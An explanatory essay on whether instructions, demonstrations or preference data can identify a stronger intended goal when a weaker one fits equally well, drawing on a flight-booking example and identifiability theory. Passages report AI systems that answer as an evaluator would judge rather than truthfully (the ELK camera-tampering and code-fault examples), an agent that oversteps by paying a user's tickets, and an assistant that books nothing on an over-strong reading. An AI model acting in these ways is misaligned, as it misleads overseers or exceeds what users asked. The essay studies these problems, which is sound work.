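# Can preference or instruction data identify a stronger intended goal when a weaker reading fits equally well?

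## Stronger and weaker readings of the same goal

People convey goals to AI systems by writing instructions, showing examples and judging the systems' outputs. This evidence usually fits more than one goal, which is a persistent problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Often the goals that fit differ only in how much they require.

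Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book "a flight under $500". The assistant finds 100 such flights, and 20 of them land before a meeting in the user's calendar. Any of the 100 flights satisfies one reading of the request, but only those 20 satisfy another, in which the user took for granted that the flight should arrive in time for the meeting.

Each reading fixes a set of acceptable behaviours. W is the set of 100 flights, and S is the set of 20, all of which are also in W. The reading that accepts only S is the *stronger reading*, and the one that accepts all of W is the *weaker reading*, because any flight that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, while 80 flights satisfy only the second. "Stronger" is meant in the logical sense that the reading rules out more behaviour, and a stronger reading isn't necessarily wiser or closer to what the user wants.

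Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) use constraints to describe tasks in a similar way in *Position*, a paper on why natural language should not fully replace programming languages. In their framework, a task has explicit constraints, which the user states, and implicit constraints, which the user expects but leaves unsaid. The acceptable outputs are those that meet every constraint of both kinds. In the flight request, the price limit is explicit and the arrival time, if the user cares about it, is implicit. Adding a constraint can only remove acceptable outputs, so every output that fits the reading with the arrival time also fits the reading without it.

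Their framework also quantifies the gap between the two readings. When all outputs are equally likely, the specificity of a task is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the number of acceptable ones. If the 100 cheap flights are the possible outputs, the weaker reading has a specificity of log₂(100/100) = 0 bits and the stronger one log₂(100/20), about 2.3 bits. The price limit supplies none of those 2.3 bits, so they have to come from the context or from something the user says or does later.

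Suppose the assistant proposes one of the 20 flights and the user approves it. The approval fits both readings, because every flight in S is also in W, and more approvals of flights in S don't change this. Approving one of the 80 later flights would refute the stronger reading, but approving a flight outside W, such as one that costs $600, would refute both. Evidence against the weaker reading alone has to come from a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which the two readings require different behaviour or different labels. The 80 later flights are such cases. If the user rejects one because it lands too late, that is evidence against the weaker reading that no number of approved early flights could provide.

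Ten approved flights that all arrive early might still seem an unlikely coincidence if the user did not care about arrival times, but how unlikely depends on how those flights came to be offered.

A goal can also be made stronger in many ways. Suppose 30 of the 100 flights are direct and 8 of those land before the meeting. "A direct flight under $500" is then a second stronger reading. Neither it nor the arrival reading implies the other, and a user's approval of one of the 8 flights doesn't show which condition mattered, or whether either did. Two readings are *rival readings* if they agree on the data collected so far, whether or not one is stronger than the other.

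Some rival readings of a goal agree only because the data happen to include no case that separates them. The best-known pair is "give true answers" and "give answers that the evaluator will call true". In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch the room through a camera. The people train a component of the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training might produce a "direct translator", which answers from the system's own model of the room, or a "human simulator", which answers as a person would after watching the video. If the people label every answer correctly, the two behave identically on the training set. They give different answers once somebody tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward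 and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an engineer labels snippets of computer code as correct or faulty. Correct labels fit both "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say", but the two predictions differ when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper calls a system that follows the second reading an evaluation simulator.

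Neither reading in this pair is stronger. An evaluator who can err will reject some true answers and accept some false ones, so each reading allows answers that the other rules out. An assistant that cannot decide between the two readings of the flight request can satisfy both by booking one of the 20 early flights. But when the evaluator gets a yes-or-no question wrong, no answer is both true and acceptable to the evaluator.

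### Underspecification and its neighbours

The flight request is an example of *underspecification*, which means that the words and their context together leave more than one reading open. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that a request may be underspecified in one setting and well specified in another. If the user had written "I must be at the meeting" a minute earlier, the same flight request would leave much less open.

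Philosophers of language distinguish underspecification from ambiguity and vagueness, and the same distinctions apply here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves "ambiguity" for expressions with several meanings, such as "bat". "I am going to visit one of my sisters" has a single clear meaning but does not specify which sister. Another of its examples, "I ordered filet mignon", closely resembles the flight case because it does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A restaurant diner who gets it raw will complain that the order did not mean that, but a customer at a butcher's shop will not. The literal meaning is the same in both places, but the restaurant customer intends something stronger.

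A request for a flight to Sydney, by contrast, could be ambiguous, since there is a Sydney in Australia and another in Nova Scotia. No destination satisfies both meanings, so the sets of acceptable flights do not overlap, let alone nest. A request for "a cheap flight" is vague. The user may have no precise limit in mind, and some fares will be neither clearly cheap nor clearly not.

Terminology in AI research is less settled. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user means to pose, and underspecified when the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. By these definitions, doubt about whether the user cares when the flight lands might count as ambiguity. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers sentences and also training data such as a set of approved flights, which has no words that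 could be ambiguous.

A wrongly specified goal is a different problem. If the user types "$500" but means "$5,000", the request excludes flights that the user would happily take, and inferring the unstated conditions correctly won't restore them. An underspecified request can be correct in everything it states. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), a study of the documents that define how networked software exchanges messages, makes this point about technical standards. Every statement in such a document may be right, yet the document may omit a situation that its own rules permit. Two manufacturers can then handle that situation in incompatible ways without either breaking a rule.

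Two recent experiments suggest that AI systems overlook this kind of silence. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared how AI agents performed on full instructions and on versions with missing or ambiguous information. When the goal itself was missing or ambiguous, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many runs paused to ask for what they needed. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. An unstated arrival time is a constraint of this kind, since an assistant can book a flight without noticing that the time was left open. However, the benchmark checks compliance against its designers' fuller instruction, so the 73-point drop doesn't measure how often real users intend a constraint they leave out.

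In the other experiment, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) sampled ten programs from each of several language models for every underspecified task. On MBPP, a collection of programming exercises, the ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50.3% and 73.0% of those tasks, depending on the model. Anyone who took this agreement as a sign of a clear instruction would have been wrong in all those cases.

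### From wishes to training data

Alignment writers came to the problem through stories about wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes whatever outcome its user specifies more probable. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user cries "Get my mother out of the building!", but the device cannot take instructions in English, so the user enters a formula that favours outcomes in proportion to her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far into the air.

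The spoken wish in the story is underspecified, because a rescue and an explosion would both get the mother out. The formula is also wrong, because it ranks the explosion above a rescue that leaves her on the pavement outside. Correcting the formula would still leave the wish underspecified, as Yudkowsky's user finds when a ban on explosions leads to the mother falling from a window and breaking her neck. The user wants her alive, unburnt and not traumatised, and nobody could finish writing the full list of conditions. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

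That conclusion is stronger than most everyday requests need, since an assistant that books flights seldom has the power to rearrange the world. In May 2024 Yudkowsky also added a note to correct a common misreading. He wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are, which affects how much it takes to give a machine the right goal, and that it does not claim a highly intelligent machine would fail to understand or predict those values. A system may therefore be able to describe the stronger reading accurately even though training has given it the weaker one as its goal.

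Training replaces the wish with data, and describing what the data can do takes a few machine learning terms. A *reward function* represents a goal numerically by scoring outcomes or actions. It could represent the weaker reading by giving 1 to each of the 100 flights and 0 to anything else, and the stronger reading by giving 1 only to the 20. Unlike sets, scores can also express degrees, as when a user would accept any of the 100 but prefers the early ones.

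A system trained on *demonstrations* learns from people performing the task. It may copy their behaviour directly, or infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour and then optimise it. A record of the user's past bookings would be a set of demonstrations.

A *preference comparison* is a judgement that one of two outputs or courses of action is better than the other. Developers usually fit a reward function to many such judgements and then train the system to score well on it. The data are relative, so they can show that one flight was judged better than another without showing whether either was good enough.

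The *likelihood* of a reading is the probability that the reading, together with a model of how the data arise, assigns to the data observed. *Bayes' rule* says how to combine it with the prior probability, the credence that the reading had before the data came in. For data D and the two readings of the flight request, the rule takes this form:

P(S | D) / P(W | D) = (P(D | S) / P(D | W)) × (P(S) / P(W))

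Suppose the two readings have equal priors and the user rejects a late flight. If that rejection has a probability of 0.9 under the stronger reading and 0.1 under the weaker one (the user might dislike the airline), the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the stronger reading. If the user instead approves an early flight, and that approval is equally likely under both readings, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The prior alone can also strongly favour the stronger reading, since most people who fly to a meeting want to arrive before it starts.

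### When the weaker reading is the intended one

A prior can mislead too. Suppose the user has arranged to join the meeting by telephone, has left the old entry in the calendar, and is flying to see a friend. Any of the 100 flights will do. An assistant that has settled on the stronger reading sees the calendar and considers only the 20 early flights. If the cheapest of those costs $460 and a later one costs $180, it spends an unnecessary $280 to arrive early. If the early flights have sold out, it reports that no suitable flight exists, although 80 remain. The assistant never books a flight the user would refuse, but in this last case it fails by the user's own standard because it books nothing.

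Wagner and colleagues call the user's state of mind here "indifferent underspecification", in which the speaker accepts any of the outcomes left open. They contrast it with "pragmatic underspecification", in which the speaker does have preferences about what was left unsaid and expects the listener to work them out or exercise good judgement. Both can produce the same written request. They also describe speakers who discover a preference only when they see a result. Such a user may have had no view about arrival times until the assistant proposed a flight that lands at midnight. In that case, there may have been no fact about which reading the user intended when they made the request.

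An agent can overreach by acting as well as by refusing unnecessarily. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified instructions for operating software systems, has a category for this, "OverScope", separate from actions on the wrong target. She et al. give an example in which a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. The agent could also have handled it by rejecting the request or notifying the user, so it spent the user's money on a stronger reading than the words or context supported. They think the agent should have listed the pending requests and asked what to do with them.

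## What it means for data to identify a goal

When an assistant has to choose between two readings of a goal, it helps to know whether the data it already has, or more data of the same kind, could settle which one is intended. We can't tell this just from knowing that both readings "fit the data equally well", because that phrase can describe three different situations.

### Three grades of fit

In the loosest sense, two readings fit equally well if the data contradict neither. The rejection of a late flight in the earlier calculation was possible under both readings, so they fit equally well in this sense. But the rejection was nine times as probable under the stronger reading, and a learner that checked only for contradictions would have missed that. Real data rarely contradict a reading outright, because people make mistakes and have reasons that an assistant can't see.

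A stricter standard requires both readings to give the data collected so far the same likelihood. The approval of an early flight met this standard and left the odds unchanged. Such a tie may exist only because of which cases have come up so far. Suppose the assistant picks each proposal at random from all 100 flights. The chance that its first three proposals are all early is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the tie will probably not last long. If the user then rejects three late flights, and each rejection is independent evidence, the odds reach 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 in favour of the stronger reading.

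The strictest standard requires both readings to give the same likelihood to everything the source could ever produce, including data that nobody has collected yet. Suppose the booking website hides any flight that clashes with the user's calendar, so that the assistant can propose only the 20 early ones. Each approval is then equally likely under both readings, and even a thousand approvals would not change the prior odds. Readings that meet this standard are *observationally equivalent* for that source, and more data of the same kind is useless only in this case. Equivalence depends on the source as well as the readings. If the website stopped hiding late flights, the same two readings would be easy to tell apart.

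*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, records of that behaviour have the same distribution under both, so no estimation method that uses only those records can tell them apart. A goal is *identifiable* from a data source when no other candidate goal would give the data the same distribution. Identifiability therefore depends on the list of candidates, and a goal can become identifiable merely because someone removed the equivalent goals from the list.

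A goal can also be identifiable but take a long time to identify. If the website let one late flight through in every 10,000 searches, the two readings would no longer be equivalent, but a user who books four flights a year would almost certainly never see a case where they differ.

### A limit on every procedure

Suppose the early flights have sold out and two users with the same calendar entry and the same past approvals have sent the same request. One must attend the meeting in person, so the right action is to book nothing and report the problem. The other will join by telephone, so the right action is to book the late flight for $180.

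An assistant that acts on these data alone has some probability q of reporting the problem, and q is the same for both users because the data are the same. Its probability of being right is q for the user who must attend and at most 1 − q for the telephone user. These add up to at most 1, so whatever method the assistant follows, it errs at least half the time with one of the two users.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves this for any two "worlds" that produce the same distribution of data but call for different actions. Extra samples don't weaken the bound, because the proof relies only on the distributions being identical.

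The bound applies to the worse of the two cases, not the average. If 95% of users who send this request must attend in person, an assistant that always reports the problem will be wrong only 5% of the time, but it will be wrong about every telephone user. An assistant that tosses a coin achieves the bound exactly, with an error rate of one half for each kind of user, but few people would prefer it.

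Either premise of the proof can fail. The data differ once the assistant asks the user a question and gets an honest answer, and Alpay and Alpay list such reliable declarations among the exceptions to their result. The right action may also be the same for both users. While early flights are still on sale at a similar price, booking one satisfies both, so the bound does not apply. It applies in full when the evaluator gets a yes-or-no question wrong and the assistant must choose between the true answer and the one the evaluator will call true.

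### Ambiguity that a use can tolerate

Not every equivalence matters, then, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a test for those that do in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They start from the set of all reward functions, which includes the person's true reward function, R\*. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data a person with that reward function would produce. The output can be a probability distribution, which represents an unlimited supply of samples.

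The learner sees f(R\*) but not R\*. With enough data, a reasonable learner settles on some reward function R′ that would have produced the same data, so that f(R′) = f(R\*). Skalse and colleagues define the *invariance partition* of the source by putting two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same group whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). The data can lead a learner to the right group, but something other than the data must determine which reward function it chooses within that group.

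Whether that choice matters depends on what the learner will do with the result. Let g be the function that returns what the user needs from a reward function, such as the best action to take. Learning R′ in place of R\* does no harm if g(R′) = g(R\*). The use can tolerate the ambiguity of the source if this holds throughout every group:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

In the flight example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions that score each of the 100 flights as 1 or 0. If the source consists of error-free verdicts on the 20 early flights, it sorts these functions into 2²⁰ groups of 2⁸⁰. If the user approves all 20, one group remains, with about 10²⁴ functions that all score the early flights 1 but differ on the late ones. The stronger reading scores every late flight 0, and the weaker reading scores every late flight 1. Readings such as "early, or else direct" fall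 between them.

If the assistant will only ever book through the website that hides late flights, it only has to identify which of the displayed flights are acceptable. Every member of the group gives the same 20, so the ambiguity is harmless, and asking the user about the other 80 would waste their time. If the website then drops its filter, the assistant has to identify which of all 100 flights are acceptable, and no two members of the group give the same answer. The data and the group are unchanged, so the ambiguity is now harmful only because the assistant is choosing from more flights.

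The test treats all errors alike, although some harm the user more than others. In the wider use, a learner that wrongly settles on the stronger reading may overpay or book nothing. One that wrongly settles on the weaker reading and picks at random will choose a late flight 80% of the time, which could make the user miss the meeting.

The framework can also compare sources of data. Verdicts on all 100 flights are less ambiguous than verdicts on the 20 early ones because they split every group further. Anything a learner computes from its data inherits their ambiguity, so training a larger model on the same 20 verdicts would not help. Combining sources can help if each separates rewards that the other leaves together. The 20 early flights and 30 direct ones include 8 that are both, so verdicts on both sets cover 42 flights and shrink each remaining group from 2⁸⁰ members to 2⁵⁸. Skalse and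 colleagues are less hopeful about the usual sources of reward data, most of which seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. Observing people in several environments could resolve more of them.

### When the environment changes

Most of their theorems concern people who make a series of decisions, and what the decisions reveal depends on how people choose. A user who always picks the best flight reveals nothing about the order of the rest. An assistant can book for the same user while that flight remains available, but once it sells out, the assistant needs a ranking it never observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who are still learning. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks to zero, the observer can in general identify only the preferred action in each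 state.

Mistakes can reveal more if they follow a known pattern. *Boltzmann-rational* people choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so they pick the second-best flight more often than the third-best, and the frequencies show how far apart the two are in value. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), every reward function that fits such behaviour ranks all policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order as the true one. Skalse and Abate regard the remaining ambiguity as unproblematic if people do choose this way and the environment stays the same.

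Two kinds of change to the reward function still can't be detected. One is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the person discounts each further step into the future. For example, a traveller might get a bonus for reaching a connecting airport and lose it again on leaving. Over a complete journey the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route, so no choice of route can reveal whether the bonus exists.

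The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Imagine three travellers who can take a train, which each of them values at 0.8, or a flight that lands on time in 90% of cases. They differ in what they want from the flight:

| Traveller | Reward if on time | Reward if late | Value of flight, 90% on time | Value of flight, 50% on time |
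|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be punctual | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Simply likes flying | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hopes for a delay | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

While 90% of flights land on time, all three travellers value the flight at 0.9 and prefer it to the train. If they sometimes choose the train by mistake, they do so equally often. An assistant that confuses one traveller with another will still make the right booking. If the on-time rate falls to 50%, the punctual traveller should switch to the train, but the other two should not.

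The possible error has no limit. Let x be the reward for landing on time and y the reward for landing late. The old choices imply only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9, so the new value, 0.5x + 0.5y, can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that the error is unlimited in the same way for every action whose consequences change. Skalse and Abate add that this holds for every true reward function, however small the change in consequences, and that a change in how strongly people discount the future causes a similar failure.

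These theorems show that some reward function in the right group would go badly wrong, but not how likely a learner is to choose it. Nobody would expect an assistant to conclude that its user hopes for delays. That conclusion fits travellers' choices perfectly, so only a belief about travellers rules it out.

One could instead restrict which rewards count as candidates. Skalse and Abate point out that S′-redistribution disappears if a reward may depend only on the situation and the action, not on the result. In the table above, that restriction leaves the traveller who simply likes flying as the only candidate, so the data identify a goal, but the wrong one for anyone who wants to be punctual.

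Economists face the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that rewards, beliefs and discounting can't be recovered from behaviour without further restrictions, partly because there are too few observations for the number of unknowns. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, a person has 30 unknown rewards, but their behaviour gives only 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each situation must sum to 1. An assumption that adds one restriction per situation supplies the missing 10 constraints and produces a unique estimate. The paper notes that this estimate can still differ from the true reward by a term that has the form of potential shaping.

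Choices also depend on beliefs, which an observer may not know. The punctual traveller, for example, acts on how reliable they think the airline is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity, in which behaviour fits several models of the world that an agent might hold, and the models imply different actions once circumstances change. When the goal is known, researchers can sometimes infer beliefs instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work on professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the players' choices of serve then identified their beliefs about which serves would win.

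### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumed that the observer knows how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. But they suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation and how the world would respond, so any remaining uncertainty can't come from a shortage of data.

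They assume that behaviour has two hidden causes. One is the person's reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer doesn't know the planner. The observer can't assume that people choose perfectly or that their mistakes are random noise, because psychologists have found many systematic errors.

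From these premises it follows that *any* reward function can explain *any* behaviour. The proof takes one line. For any R, choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, and then p(R) = π. Complete knowledge of what a person does therefore rules out no goal whatsoever. In terms of likelihoods,

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the observer can't calculate this without P(p), a prior over planners, which the behaviour doesn't supply.

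Suppose a user once booked a flight that landed an hour after a meeting began. They may not have cared about being there at the start, which is the weaker reading, or they may have cared and misread the time zone. If they had previously booked twenty flights that landed in time for their meetings, a mistake would be more plausible, but only to an observer who already assumes that mistakes are rare.

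Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish uncertainty about the planner from two familiar kinds of ambiguity. Ambiguity about the scale of the rewards is harmless, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which actions are best. Other ambiguities disappear if one can observe a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. Uncertainty about the planner may remain no matter how many environments one observes, because the person may err in all of them.

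The potential loss of reward is large. *Regret* is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. An assistant that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't rule out a loss of that size. Like the one-half error bound, this result describes the worst case and doesn't estimate what usually happens.

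Ordinary habits can cause the same problem as a planner that ignores its goal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds that a person prefers option i to option j as β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η, where v is how much the person values each option, β is how much they attend to the difference, and η is a default tendency to choose one of the two regardless of value. Suppose a user picks flight A over flight B 80% of the time, which makes the log-odds about 1.39. The user may value A more by 1.39, give the difference full attention (β = 1) and have no default. Or they may value both equally and have a default of 1.39 towards A, perhaps because it comes first on the page. They may even value B more by 1 and have a default of 2.39 towards A. All three accounts fit the 80% figure, and the paper concludes that neither more passive samples nor a larger model can recover the person's considered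 preferences on their own.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to showing that a learner can't solve this problem by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do to deal with contrived ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and ask which pairs (p, R) are simplest.

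No pair can be much simpler than the policy it explains, because a short instruction ("apply p to R") turns the pair into the policy. Three easily constructed pairs come close to this minimum. The first gives the person no preferences and a planner that just outputs π. The second gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, so every missed meeting counts as what the person wanted. The third reverses the signs in the second, so the person always does what they like least. Each takes only a few lines of program beyond the description of π, so all three are among the simplest explanations available.

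The reversal also works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If p and R describe a user who wants to be on time but sometimes misreads time zones, −p and −R describe a user who wants to be late but nearly always fails. The two descriptions differ in length by little more than two minus signs, so no reasonable preference for simplicity will distinguish them.

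Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, from informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A realistic planner has to specify people's biases in detail, including why thinking about an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and with their own earlier judgements, so any particular account contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but its own reversal will still be equally simple.

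The result depends on the programming language. The theorem applies to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. One could design a language in which the program for the sensible explanation is a single character, but choosing a language to favour that explanation requires already knowing which explanation is sensible. Simplicity still doesn't single out the sensible explanation if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

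Simplicity can also break a tie when mistakes are not the issue. Suppose each extra bit in a reading's description halves its prior probability, and adding "lands before the meeting" to "under $500" takes 10 bits. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the weaker reading. If each rejection of a late flight multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the stronger reading, the weaker reading is still slightly ahead after three rejections, but the stronger one leads by about 6 to 1 after four. On the website that hides late flights, none can be rejected, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 indefinitely.

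Simplicity doesn't always favour the weaker reading. Lengthening a reading makes it stronger if the addition is a condition joined by "and", but weaker if it is an exception joined by "or". For example, "lands before the meeting" is both simpler and stronger than "lands before the meeting or costs under $100". Preferring simplicity means choosing the reading with the shorter description, but people leave conditions unstated for reasons that have little to do with their length. What counts as simple for a neural network in training is a separate, empirical question.

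### What people already know about each other

A theorem about learners that start with only a preference for short programs may seem to have little practical importance, because people and language models start with much more. People constantly infer each other's aims, and they often agree about them. Someone who sees a man run for a bus and miss it doesn't wonder whether he wanted to miss it. Language models have trained on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people want and how they fail to get it.

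Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree. They infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. On their view, a person who watches the man at the bus stop can identify his goal only by making such an assumption.

Written text doesn't remove the need for an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals. A policy here covers everything a person does, including what they say and write. A traveller's complaint about missing a meeting is good evidence that they wanted to attend, provided that complaints usually reflect what people want. The reversed explanation, in which the traveller wanted to miss the meeting, treats the complaint as one more thing they did contrary to their own wishes. A language model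 that interprets the complaint in the ordinary way may well be right, but it relies on an assumption that can't be proved from the text.

Being able to inspect a person's reasoning would only partly help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and think that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her call fits both goals, although they are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half. This check works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest.

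The reply establishes that an assumption is necessary, but a necessary assumption can still be modest and true. Skalse and Abate's work gives some idea of how modest it can be. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices will still find the best policies for people who don't follow that formula exactly, as long as they sometimes take every action and take the best actions most often. This condition excludes the reversed explanation, in which people usually do what is worst for them. To rank all policies correctly, however, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy people's choices are. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choices has no such margin for error.

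Even the modest assumption fails when the most common choice is a mistake. If most travellers underestimate how long it takes to get from the airport to the city, they will usually book flights that land too late for their meetings. A learner that trusts their most frequent choice will conclude that they don't mind missing the start, and more bookings of the same kind will make it more confident in that wrong conclusion.

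## Learning from examples of acceptable behaviour alone

Suppose the user never makes a mistake, so every flight in their booking record was acceptable to them. The record still contains only *positive examples*, examples of acceptable behaviour with nothing marked as unacceptable. Every booked flight that landed before a meeting fits both readings of the flight request. Whether such a record can reveal the stronger reading depends on which other readings are possible and how the examples got into the record.

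### Gold's model

E. Mark Gold studied this problem for languages in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He treated languages as sets of sentences, but his model applies to sets of anything. The learner has a list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and a teacher secretly picks one of them as the target, K. The teacher then shows the learner members of K one at a time, forever. They can come in any order and repeat, but every member of K must eventually appear. After each example, the learner guesses which candidate is K. It *identifies K in the limit* if, after finitely many examples, its guess is right and never changes again.

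The learner does not have to know when it has reached that point. Any single set is trivial to identify, since a learner could guess that set every time, so Gold asked whether one method could succeed for every set in a collection, whatever order the examples came in.

For some simple collections of candidates, no method can always identify the right one. If the candidates are all the finite sets of whole numbers, the learner can guess the set of numbers it has seen so far, which will be right once every member of the true set K has appeared. Adding one more candidate, the set of all whole numbers, makes the collection impossible to identify.

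A learner that can identify every finite set of whole numbers cannot also identify the set of all whole numbers. Suppose a teacher shows it 1, 1, 1 and so on until it guesses {1}. It must eventually do so, because this could be a complete presentation of {1}. The teacher then alternates 1 and 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, adds 3, and continues in the same way. Every whole number eventually appears, so this is a legitimate presentation of the set of all whole numbers, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that set.

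In terms of goals, the infinite set is the weakest possible reading, which accepts any behaviour, and each finite set is a stronger reading that accepts only the behaviours in it. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, explain why a learner can't solve such problems just by discarding the candidates that its examples contradict. If a candidate lacks some member of K, as a reading that is too strong does, that member eventually appears and the learner can discard the candidate. But a reading that is too weak contains all of K and more, so it fits every positive example and can never be ruled out this way.

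### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections are identifiable from positive examples. Her condition is that each candidate Lᵢ has a *tell-tale*, a finite set Tᵢ of members of Lᵢ such that no candidate containing Tᵢ is a proper subset of Lᵢ. Once the examples include all of Tᵢ, the learner can guess Lᵢ, because no stronger reading fits them. (If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure that lists the tell-tales.) Gold's collection fails the condition because the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of whole numbers is itself a stronger candidate.

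Other infinite collections do have a tell-tale for every candidate. Let Lᵢ be the multiples of i, so that L₁ contains every whole number, L₂ the even numbers and L₃ the multiples of 3. These candidates form endless chains, since the multiples of 2 include the multiples of 4, which include the multiples of 8, and L₁ fits any examples. But the single number i is a tell-tale for Lᵢ. If another candidate Lⱼ contains i, then j divides i, so Lⱼ contains all the multiples of i and can't be a proper subset of Lᵢ.

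A learner can identify these sets by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of its examples. If K is the even numbers and the first examples are 12, 18 and 8, it guesses the multiples of 12, then of 6, then of 2. Each change makes the divisor smaller, so the guess can change only finitely many times, and it is right by the time 2 itself appears.

Any finite list of candidates also meets the tell-tale condition. We can build a tell-tale for Lᵢ by picking, for each candidate that is a proper subset of Lᵢ, one member of Lᵢ that the subset lacks. For the weaker reading of the flight request, a single late flight is enough. If the weaker reading is the only other candidate, the tell-tale for the stronger reading can be empty.

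### Guessing the smallest set that fits

The method for multiples follows what linguists call the *subset principle*, which is to guess the smallest candidate that fits and widen the guess only when an example forces it. For the flight request, the learner starts with the stronger reading and switches permanently to the weaker one if the examples include a late flight. So it is right from the start if the user meant the stronger reading, and from the first late flight if the user meant the weaker one. A learner that started with the weaker reading could never correct a wrong guess.

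This success depends on Gold's assumption that every member of the intended set eventually appears. If a user would accept any of the 100 flights, the learner must at some point see the user accept a late one. If the website hides late flights, the learner never sees this and will keep the stronger reading, even if the user always joins meetings by telephone.

An assistant can cause the same problem through its own behaviour. Suppose its only examples are the user's approvals of flights it has proposed. If it has guessed the stronger reading and proposes only early flights, it will never receive the approval of a later flight that would correct it.

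The subset principle also needs a short list of candidates. Three approved flights may fit "lands before the meeting", but they may also fit "lands before the meeting and is direct", "is direct and leaves from the nearer airport", or even a list of exactly those three flights. The subset principle finds the arrival-time reading only if somebody has already ruled out the stronger readings that fit. If every set of flights is a candidate, the smallest one that fits is always the list of examples so far. With only 100 flights, this learner will eventually be right, but only once it has seen every acceptable flight and has none left to generalise to. If there are infinitely many possible behaviours and "anything is acceptable" is also a candidate, Gold's result applies and no method can be sure of success.

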